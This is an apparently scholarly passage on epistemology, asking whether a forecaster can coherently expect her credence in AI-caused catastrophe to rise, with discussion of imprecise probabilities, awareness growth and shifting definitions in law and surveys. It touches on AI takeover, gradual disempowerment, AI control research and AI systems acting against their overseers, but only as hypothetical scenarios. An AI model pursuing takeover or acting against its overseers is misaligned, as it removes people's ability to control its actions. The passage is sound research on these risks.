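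Steele and Stefánsson raise this objection to their own Dutch book argument. They reply that a person can predict how becoming aware of something new may affect her credences in propositions she already understands, without predicting what that new thing will be. Even though the forecaster can't list the possible discoveries, she can list the credences in C that they might leave her with, since all of these lie between 0 and 100%. Similarly, a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist can judge how much the specialist's report might change her diagnosis without knowing which tests the specialist will run.

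This answers the part of the objection about the missing list, but the forecaster also needs a probability for each item on the new list. She might look at how past discoveries changed her credence. Suppose the changes over the last five years were +3, 0, +2, −1 and +1 percentage points. If she expects next year to resemble these, she expects a rise of one point, the average, and she should raise her credence by that much now. She can't repeat this correction every year from the same record, because those changes happened before she began correcting for future discoveries.

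Someone whose credence in C is new, or who thinks that next year's AI systems will be unlike any before them, may have no useful record. She might then have no opinion about where her credence will be in a year. If so, Premise 3 fails for her and the weaker form of Awareness Reflection doesn't constrain her, but she also can't claim to expect a rise. To defend an expected rise with this objection, she would have to know that the unknown discoveries would raise her credence, but have no idea how much they would raise it or how likely they are. That state of mind is possible, but a single number can't represent it.

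### The case for severe imprecision

Some philosophers represent such states of mind with a set of probability functions instead of one. In an example from *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), someone puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk at 0.45 to 0.65. She does not regard any value in this range as more likely than another to be right. If she gave the values weights, she could average them into a single probability.

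DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good overall should have extremely imprecise estimates of what their actions will achieve. One of his reasons is that the catch-all, which covers the considerations they haven't thought of, is so hard to assess. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that her campaign might help misaligned AI systems take over by winning them human sympathy. To decide whether to become more pessimistic about the considerations she still hasn't thought of, and by how much, she needs to know how likely she was to think of this one under different assumptions about what the others are.

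The example gave the forecaster with few or many hidden failure modes exactly this information, but DiGiovanni thinks our evidence doesn't settle such numbers. People tend to discover hypotheses that interest them or that their friends discuss. A bias towards action may make them think of reasons a project will work, while some kinds of risk aversion make them think of reasons it will backfire. He doesn't think we can assume these biases cancel out, because we don't know which way they lean overall.

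His other reason is that the hypotheses people do have are very coarse. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which humans get nothing and futures in which they keep 1% of the reachable universe. One reasonable probability function might give these 80% and 20%, and another the reverse. In his view, dividing the possibilities further doesn't help enough, because each part is still vague and needs its own catch-all.

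DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that working on it could change the probability that a rogue AI permanently takes charge of the future by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The work could raise the probability by, for example, making AI companies complacent. He says the figures are made up, and that this is the point, because more precise ones would be even more arbitrary. After adding similar ranges for other outcomes, he concludes that we can't say whether the work is better or worse than doing nothing.

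This conclusion concerns the total value of an action across the whole future, and C is much narrower. A forecaster could have no idea whether AI control makes the distant future better and still have a fairly definite credence that AI will cause a catastrophe. But his argument about the catch-all does apply to her residual. If she gives her listed scenarios a total probability of 5% and thinks any probability from 0 to 25% is reasonable for the unlisted ones, her credence in C is the interval from 5% to 30%.

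### Replies to DiGiovanni

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, and Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

Most of the prizewinning criticism concerns how to act on imprecise credences, and accepts the imprecision. DiGiovanni uses the maximality rule, on which one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. Suppose an AI company can adopt a full safety programme, a patchy one or none. Compared with none, the full programme is worth 10 if there would otherwise be a catastrophe and −2 if there would not. The patchy one is worth 4 or −1.5. The expected values at each end of the forecaster's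 interval are:

| | C at 5% | C at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Patchy programme | −1.23 | +0.15 |
| No programme | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between full and none | −0.7 | +0.8 |

The maximality rule doesn't rank the three programmes, because each beats each of the others somewhere in the interval. Thornley points out that an action that isn't best on any probability function in the set, such as the patchy programme, will always do worse than some random choice between other actions. Here the coin toss beats the patchy programme at every value from 5% to 30%, so the forecaster can rule that programme out without narrowing her interval. One of the judges, commenting in *Results*, found the argument neat but doubted how much it achieves, because an action that survives by being best on one probability function may be terrible on another.

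The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that the maximality rule's results change too abruptly. If the forecaster's interval ran from 17% to 30%, the full programme would be better than none throughout, so the rule would favour it. If the interval started at 16%, the rule would no longer favour either option. Yet the exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* suggests comparing the midpoints of the expected values, which change only slightly when the boundaries do. For the interval from 5% to 30%, the midpoint for the full programme is 0.1, so the forecaster has a weak reason to prefer it to none. A judge replied that the boundaries may be too fuzzy even for that comparison.

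Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, challenges the imprecision itself. He thinks unawareness is often just unfinished thinking. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. She may not yet have put these facts together and realised that a campaign against beef could increase the time animals spend on factory farms.

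West in effect applies the reflection principle to further thinking, assuming that a rational person can't predict which way it will move her estimate. It follows that the total squared movement she expects in her estimate, R, equals the variance of the estimate she will end up with. If v is the amount by which one action now seems better than another, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

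P(further thinking reverses the ranking) ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v| / √R)²]

The forecaster can apply the same inequality to C. Suppose her estimate is 16% and she would stop supporting strict regulation if it fell to 10%. If √R is 3 points, the chance that more thinking will lower her estimate to 10% or below is at most 1 / (1 + 2²), or 20%. If √R is 12 points, the limit is 80%, which is too high to be of much use to her. West suggests estimating R from how much one's estimate has changed so far. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing.

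Pedro Afonso objected in the comments that such heuristics work in chess because new positions resemble the games on which people developed the engines. West agreed that the estimate of R depends on this kind of resemblance, although the inequality doesn't. His approach also assumes that people usually think of the most important considerations first, and he accepts that if a new one upsets our estimates every day, there is no limit to how confused we should think we are. The approach is more helpful for failure modes like military escalation, which anyone can work out from familiar facts, than for those that depend on concepts nobody has yet. A wide interval is easiest to defend for this second kind.

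### Reflection with a credence of 5% to 30%

If the forecaster keeps her interval, the simplest way to extend the reflection principle to her is to apply it to each probability function in her set. Each function gives C a single value between 5% and 30%, and this value must equal the later credence she would expect under that function.

Now suppose she is certain that someone will think of a scenario worth 3 percentage points this year. Her listed total will then be 8%, and she expects her interval to run from 8% to 30%. Under every function in her set, her expected later credence is at least 8%, so none of them can assign C less than 8% today. If she is sure that an unlisted scenario is worth 3 percentage points, she can't also regard a residual of 0 as reasonable. If she thinks the discovery is only 60% likely and her interval would otherwise stay at 5% to 30%, the lowest value she can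 defend today is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 5%, or 6.8%.

Other predictions restrict her present credence in different ways:

| What she predicts for next year | What her credence in C can be today |
|---|---|
| An interval from 3% to 40% | Anything from 3% to 40% |
| Exactly 15% | 15% |
| Exactly 5% or exactly 30%, with no view on which is likelier | Anything from 5% to 30% |
| Exactly 5% or exactly 30%, with 30% at least as likely | Anything from 17.5% to 30% |

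In the first row, she expects to become less definite, and her present interval of 5% to 30% is acceptable because it lies within the later one. The present interval is also acceptable in the third row, where she has no idea how likely either result is. This is the case where the objection about undefined expectations succeeds, and the principle only keeps her within the range of credences she can foresee.

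The last row represents someone who can't put a figure on the chances but thinks she is at least as likely to end up at the high credence as at the low one. That judgement alone puts her expected credence at 17.5% or more (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%), which rules out the lower half of her interval. The principle therefore applies to her even if her expectation is imprecise and her credence is vague.

DiGiovanni's position is consistent with the principle, because he denies that we can tell whether the considerations we haven't discovered would, on balance, raise or lower our estimate. A forecaster who agrees with him can keep her range of 5% to 30% as long as she makes no prediction that conflicts with it. If she also says that new failure modes will probably make her more worried, she is claiming to know something about what the catch-all contains, and her current estimate should reflect that.

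## When the meaning of "catastrophe" shifts

The second half of premise 2 is that C, the proposition that AI causes catastrophe, keeps its content. But each year the forecaster writes a number next to the sentence "AI causes catastrophe", and that sentence can come to express a different proposition. The reflection principle applies only to propositions. If she changes what she means by "catastrophe", the number can rise even though she has not changed her mind about anything.

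### One sentence, two propositions

Suppose "catastrophe" has a narrow sense and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, at least a tenth of humanity dies. In the broad sense, the damage exceeds $1 billion, a figure that appears in American AI laws. The forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the narrow sense and a 40% chance in the broad sense. She currently uses the narrow sense, but she is about to start work at a regulator and thinks there is an even chance that she will adopt the broad sense there. She expects nothing at the new job to change either credence.

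| | Today | Next year, if she keeps the narrow sense | Next year, if she adopts the broad sense | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| More than $1 billion in damage | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Her figure for "AI causes catastrophe" | 5% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |

Her expected figure for the sentence is more than four times her current one, but she doesn't expect her credence in either proposition to change, so she satisfies the reflection principle.

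A bookmaker can't make a sure profit from her either. Suppose she sells a ticket on "AI causes catastrophe" for 5 cents today and, having adopted the broad sense, buys one for 40 cents next year. Each ticket pays $1, and the bookmaker settles each in the sense she had in mind when she traded it. Her gains and losses in cents are:

| | Ticket sold | Ticket bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies | −95 | +60 | −35 |
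| More than $1 billion in damage, but fewer deaths | +5 | +60 | +65 |
| Neither | +5 | −40 | −35 |

She gives these outcomes probabilities of 5%, 35% and 60%, so she expects to break even on average. The earlier Dutch book worked because she bought back the same ticket she had sold. Here the two tickets have the same words on them but pay out in different circumstances.

A bet could also depend on what "catastrophe" means next year. Forecasters make roughly this kind of bet when they enter a competition whose organisers leave the word undefined and interpret it later. If the meaning the organisers choose doesn't depend on what AI does, a forecaster should pay 22.5 cents for such a ticket today. Its price next year will be 5 or 40 cents, which averages 22.5. The reflection principle holds for this bet too, because "whatever people will then call a catastrophe happens" is a third proposition,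 with its own credence.

A forecaster at 10% can consistently expect to say 15% on average next year if she thinks there is an even chance that she will by then use "catastrophe" for something she already considers 20% likely. To check whether this explains the rise, someone can ask her what probability she expects to give next year to a catastrophe in today's sense. If she answers 10%, she expects only her use of the word to change. If she answers 13%, three of the five points come from an expected change of opinion, and she has to justify those three in some other way.

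She can use this defence only if she has some idea of the sense of "catastrophe" she is moving to. Otherwise she has no grounds for thinking that her probability of catastrophe in that sense would be higher. And if she does have some idea, she can give that probability now.

### New concepts, sharper concepts and new scenarios

The forecaster at the regulator replaces one concept with another. More often, people start with a vague concept and make it more precise. Someone who has never defined "catastrophe" might be sure that the death of a tenth of humanity would be one and that the death of a hundred people would not, and have no settled view about a million deaths. Suppose her credences are as follows:

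| Deaths that AI causes | Credence |
|---|---|
| At least a million | 12% |
| At least ten million | 9% |
| At least a tenth of humanity | 5% |

If all three cut-offs are acceptable ways to make her concept precise, any figure from 5% to 12% is a fair report of her opinion. If she says 5% today, then next year settles on a million deaths as the cut-off and says 12%, none of the credences in the table has changed. She would have been clearer if she had given the range or the table from the start.

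A new scenario can make her decide what counts as a catastrophe. She may never have needed to decide whether two million deaths are enough until she hears of an AI-designed crop disease that would starve that many people. Her awareness grows and her concept becomes more precise in the same conversation, so she can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. The table helps to separate them. If hearing of the crop disease raises the top row from 12% to 13%, her estimate of what will happen has changed by one percentage point, whether or not she decides to call two million deaths a catastrophe.

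A new scenario can also fit someone's existing concept of catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover or any AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people may lose their influence over those institutions. Each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

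Whether gradual disempowerment changes the meaning of C depends on what the forecaster meant by C before she heard of the scenario. Suppose she counted any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe but had imagined only sudden losses. Gradual disempowerment is then a new way for the same C to happen. If she raises her probability on hearing of it, she is changing her opinion of the same proposition. If she had expected to raise it, she should have already included the expected increase in her residual.

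Now suppose that by "catastrophe" she meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity. She gives gradual disempowerment a probability of 4%, which includes 1% for a version in which that many people die, perhaps because the institutions that control food and energy stop providing for them. Only that 1% belongs in her old C. If she adds all 4% to her figure, 3 percentage points of the increase come from broadening her definition of catastrophe, even though the scenario is new to her and alarming.

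### Asking the earlier self

To tell these cases apart, it can help to ask whether the forecaster's earlier self would have called the scenario a catastrophe if someone had described it to her. If so, her old concept already covered it and the reflection principle applies. If she would have said that it was bad but not what she meant, her concept has changed.

The person describing the scenario to the forecaster should say what happens in it, but not how likely it is or what other people call it. The forecaster can also take the test in advance by writing down today which of several borderline outcomes she would count as catastrophes. These might include a world where nobody dies but people can no longer replace their governments, and one where a billion people die over a century from causes in which AI plays some part. Next year she can judge the same outcomes again and compare her answers.

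Mahtani's account of unawareness gives the test some support. If a guest can have an attitude towards a second tenant who has never crossed his mind, a forecaster can be disposed to classify a scenario she has never heard of. But *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* also shows why such dispositions are hard to identify. Mahtani notes that becoming conscious of a belief can strengthen or weaken it, as when a patient in therapy brings a deeply held belief to mind and then dismisses it. Similarly, the forecaster's immediate verdict on gradual disempowerment might differ from her verdict an hour later, and it isn't obvious which verdict reflects what she meant all along.

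The test is inconclusive where the old concept was vague. If someone had asked the earlier self whether two million deaths would be a catastrophe, she might have replied that she had never thought about it and could go either way. In that case, her later decision to count two million deaths as a catastrophe neither follows from her old meaning nor conflicts with it.

The earlier self's answer can also depend on the description. One could describe gradual disempowerment as a future in which people live comfortably while machines do the work and run the institutions, or as one in which humanity permanently loses the power to change anything that matters to it. If she would have called it a catastrophe under only one of these descriptions, her old concept doesn't settle whether it is one.

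Scenarios that depend on radically new concepts are harder still, because the earlier self could not understand them until someone had taught her those concepts. By then she might have a different idea of what is worth protecting. Hill (2013), in *Awareness and equilibrium*, doubts that a person's commitments are independent of what she is aware of. If he is right, there may be no fact about what the earlier self was committed to counting as a catastrophe. There may only be a fact about what she would say after learning more, and her answer could depend on how she learned it.

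The forecaster can't use these gaps to explain away every rise in her probability. Military escalation that ends in nuclear war easily passes the test, as do most of the failure modes on her list.

### What "causes" covers

The word "causes" can shift in the same way, perhaps with less chance that anyone will notice. Suppose the forecaster divides the ways in which AI might be involved in the death of a tenth of humanity into three groups that do not overlap:

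| How AI is involved | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it | 4% | 4% |
| People deliberately use AI to do the harm | 6% | 10% |
| Governments fight over access to AI chips, but no AI system does anything harmful | 5% | 15% |

If she counts only the top two rows today, her credence in C is 10%. If she spends a year with colleagues who also count wars over AI, she may say 15%, even though the definition of "catastrophe" has not changed. She can foresee this without expecting to learn anything about AI or war.

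We can also ask whether the earlier self would have said that AI caused a particular catastrophe. She might well be unsure if governments had gone to war over chip factories. She might also be unsure if a group had used an AI system to design a pathogen but could have managed without it, because AI would have contributed to the deaths without being necessary for them. In gradual disempowerment, people choose at every step to hand over a little more control, so she would have to decide whether AI caused the result or people caused it using AI.

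Lawmakers faced the same problem with New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm involving a model and other software "if the model did not materially contribute to the harm". It also excludes risks from the release of information that is otherwise publicly available. A model can materially contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, so the pathogen would probably count if the AI system gave substantial help. The war over chips probably would not, because no model contributed to it.

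### When a proposition stays the same

Theories of awareness growth treat this problem differently. Mahtani raises it in a footnote about the guest who thinks of a second tenant. A defender of Reverse Bayesianism could say that "a tenant is singing" expresses a different proposition after the guest has this thought, so the rule doesn't relate his old credence to his new one. Mahtani warns that saying this about every change of awareness would leave the rule with no content. But she grants that if a proposition is a set of possible worlds, it is difficult to say which worlds belonged to "a tenant is singing" before the guest thought of the second tenant.

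The same warning applies to the reflection principle. If every new failure mode replaced C with another proposition, no forecaster could violate the principle by expecting her credence in C to rise. She also could not say she had been wrong about C, because her later opinions would always be about a different proposition.

Steele and Stefánsson would treat C as the same proposition for as long as the forecaster does, as with the physicists' hypothesis about the speed of light. That is a sensible default, but it misses any change of meaning that she hasn't noticed. Their model is meant to explain her credences, not what her words mean, so it leaves basic propositions uninterpreted. It can show how C relates to new possibilities only once someone has established by other means that C is still the same proposition.

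De Canson says an advantage of the refinement view is that nobody has to work out which propositions are the old ones, because they all persist. The propositions do persist, but the words used to express them can still change meaning. Suppose the man with the wrapped book had never heard of graphic novels and thought of a novel as a book that tells a long story in prose. When he learns about graphic novels, his old proposition is still in his algebra. But if he starts calling them novels, the word "novel" now expresses a broader proposition. Likewise, the forecaster's old C could remain in her algebra, still at 10%, while she uses the word "catastrophe" for something broader.

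People can also mistake two descriptions of the same possibility for two possibilities. De Canson mentions a person who treats "the book is by bell hooks" and "the book is by Gloria Jean Watkins" as different possibilities, not knowing that both names belong to the same author. A forecaster could similarly list "AI systems take over the state" and "elected governments lose all real power to AI" as two failure modes, add their probabilities, and count one outcome twice.

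*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) separates two stages that other accounts tend to treat as one. In awareness revision, a person works out which propositions she can now distinguish and which of them are the same as propositions she had before. In belief extension, she assigns credences to the result. Roussos argues that Mahtani's examples show that we need a theory of awareness revision before we can state a rule such as Reverse Bayesianism. His version of the rule takes the propositions identified in the first stage as its input, which allows it to handle cases like Mahtani's.

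The forecaster has to work in the same order, settling what C means before she compares probabilities. Suppose she had defined catastrophe as "escape or a pathogen kills a tenth of humanity" because she thought those were the only ways it could happen. When she hears of military escalation, she can read her old C either as written or as "AI kills a tenth of humanity by any route". She had never had to choose between the two. If she picks the wider reading and then gives it 12%, she can use the reflection principle to compare that 12% with her earlier 10%. If she picks the narrower one, she has to compare the 10% with her new probability for escape and pathogens alone.

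Roussos's model doesn't specify how people make this choice, but he proposes that they make it conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery hasn't disturbed. If the forecaster originally chose a tenth of humanity as her threshold because losses on that scale would be hard to recover from, discovering the risk of military escalation doesn't disturb that reasoning. She should then keep the wider proposition as her C and drop the assumption that there were only two routes to it. Roussos works out the proposal only for a special case and calls it partial. It also gives less guidance when a discovery does disturb her reasoning. For example, learning about gradual disempowerment might convince her that deaths were never a good measure of what she feared.

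### When values become clearer

In that case the forecaster has learned something about her own values. She might think that by "catastrophe" she always meant a bad enough outcome, and that she is only now learning which outcomes are bad enough.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) models this kind of discovery. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. On reflection, they realise that they can divide it in different ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have the part they care about most. They keep the same values and apply them to more specific options.

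London and Mohseni propose a reflection principle for values. If U₀(A) is how much a person values an option A now and U₁(A) is how much she will value it after thinking it through in more detail, then

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

where E is her present expectation. If she expects to value the option less once she has thought about it, she should value it less now. She can still expect to gain from thinking. Suppose a government values "let AI systems run public services" at −10, because it sees an even chance that the details will prove to be worth +30 or −50. If it draws a distinction between services that people can override, worth +30, and services that they cannot, worth −50, the average is still −10 when each version is equally likely. But now the government can choose the version worth +30. London and Mohseni prove that, when thinking costs nothing, the expected value of a person's best option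 goes up if she satisfies their principle and thinks that the versions may differ in value.

The principle has a surprising consequence for words like "catastrophe", which apply only beyond some threshold. Suppose the forecaster calls an outcome a catastrophe if its value is below −50. She gives a 5% probability to a sudden disaster far below that line, and 20% to a comfortable but permanent loss of human influence, which she values at −40. She isn't sure about the −40, and expects that after a year of thought she will value that outcome at either −10 or −70, with equal probability.

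Her expected valuation is still −40, so she satisfies London and Mohseni's principle. But there is a 50% chance that she will come to call the comfortable loss of influence a catastrophe. If she does, her probability that AI causes catastrophe will be 25%; otherwise it will be 5%. She therefore expects her future probability to be 15%, although today it is 5%. The expected probability is higher because she only calls an outcome a catastrophe if its value is low enough. The possible valuations of −10 and −70 average to −40, but only −70 is low enough to count.

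Whether this rise is consistent with reflection depends on what she means by "catastrophe". If she means an outcome that she would judge below −50 after careful thought, she should say 15% today, because she already thinks there is an even chance that she would judge the comfortable loss of influence that way. If she means an outcome below −50 by her present valuations, her credence is 5% now and she should expect it to be 5% next year. Many people probably mean the first, at least when they use the word to decide what to work on. In that case, they can't dismiss an expected rise as just a change of definition.

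London and Mohseni restrict their results to cases in which a person specifies more precisely what she is already committed to, and exclude experiences that transform her preferences. If the forecaster expects that, after a year among people who don't mind losing influence to machines, she won't mind it either, she has no similar reason to adopt her later valuation now.

### Definitions in law and in surveys

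A legal definition of catastrophe can be much broader than what most people mean by the word. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A crash that seriously injured everyone on a full bus could exceed the casualty threshold.

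The definition is also narrower than the ordinary word in some respects. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out the conditions of a near-identical definition in more detail. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Gradual disempowerment isn't a single incident, so it would fall outside the definition even if it ended in human extinction. A forecaster's credence in a catastrophe under California law is almost certainly higher than her credence in the death of a tenth of humanity, but she can't infer this from the lower threshold of 50 people alone, because neither proposition entails the other.

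While the bill was before the legislature, its threshold fell from more than 100 people, in an analysis for a California Assembly committee, to more than 50, in a later Assembly analysis. Summaries can change it further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two states, gives California's threshold as 50 or more deaths and omits serious injuries. A forecaster who relied on this summary would be estimating the probability of a much rarer event.

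In the same comparison, New York's term is "critical harm", and its threshold is 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the law, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says an agreed amendment was introduced on January 6, 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by Cooley, another law firm, explains that the amendment changed what large developers must describe, from how they would reduce the risk of "critical harm" to how they handle "catastrophic risk". Cooley lists this among the changes that bring New York into line with California. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a forecast of "critical harm under the RAISE Act" made in December 2025 used a definition that was dropped before the law came into force.

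Surveys of experts use much higher thresholds, and the answers depend heavily on which one the question contains. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, held a tournament in 2022 in which the same people estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years, and the chance that it would cause human extinction. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report these medians for the period to 2100:

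| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Experts put the risk of AI catastrophe at 12% or 3%, depending on how the question defines catastrophe. A forecaster could therefore go from 3% to 12% just by answering a different question, without changing her mind about AI.

Other differences in wording affect how people judge a proposition as well as which proposition they judge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was 5% among those asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It was 10% among those asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will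 cause that outcome. The second question covers only one of the ways AI advances could lead to the outcome, so the difference in meaning should, if anything, have lowered the answers. The more likely explanation is the one from the experiments on lists, that a specific description brings more to mind.

Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, so their estimates are out of date, but the gaps between answers to different wordings still show how much a forecaster's estimate can depend on the question. If she answers one version this year and another next year, she should not treat the difference between her answers as a trend.

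### Fixing a definition in advance

The forecaster can avoid this problem by writing down a definition now and keeping to it. For example, she could define C as the proposition that, before 2100, AI systems materially contribute to the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If she expects her credence in C to rise, she can no longer explain this by saying that she will mean something else by "catastrophe". A fixed definition also makes her past estimates comparable, so she can tell whether new failure modes have changed her opinion or only how she uses the word.

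Some vagueness will remain. "Materially contribute" is no more precise in her definition than in New York's, and she may have to decide whether a famine that followed an AI-related financial crash counts. She can reduce the problem by recording her verdicts on a few such cases in advance, but not on cases that nobody has thought of.

A precise definition can also leave out much of what she cares about. If she chose the tenth-of-humanity definition before hearing of gradual disempowerment, she might now believe that humanity is quite likely to lose control of its future while most people stay alive. Her credence in C would barely change. She would satisfy the reflection principle, and anyone who looked only at that credence would conclude that she was no more worried than before.

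She could add a clause about permanent loss of control, but if she kept the same label and graph, the line would jump even if her answer to the old question hadn't changed. It is better to keep the old question and add a new one beside it. She should also estimate how she would have answered the new question a year earlier, had she been able to understand it then. If that estimate is 8% and she now says 12%, her probability has risen by four percentage points. If she can't make the estimate, her record for the new question starts with today's answer.

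Separate probabilities for different thresholds would also be more useful to other people than a single figure. A regulator enforcing a law about incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people needs a different probability from a philanthropist who wants to prevent extinction. If the forecaster gives each of them the probability of the outcome they care about, neither has to know what she means by "catastrophe". But each of her credences still has to satisfy the reflection principle.
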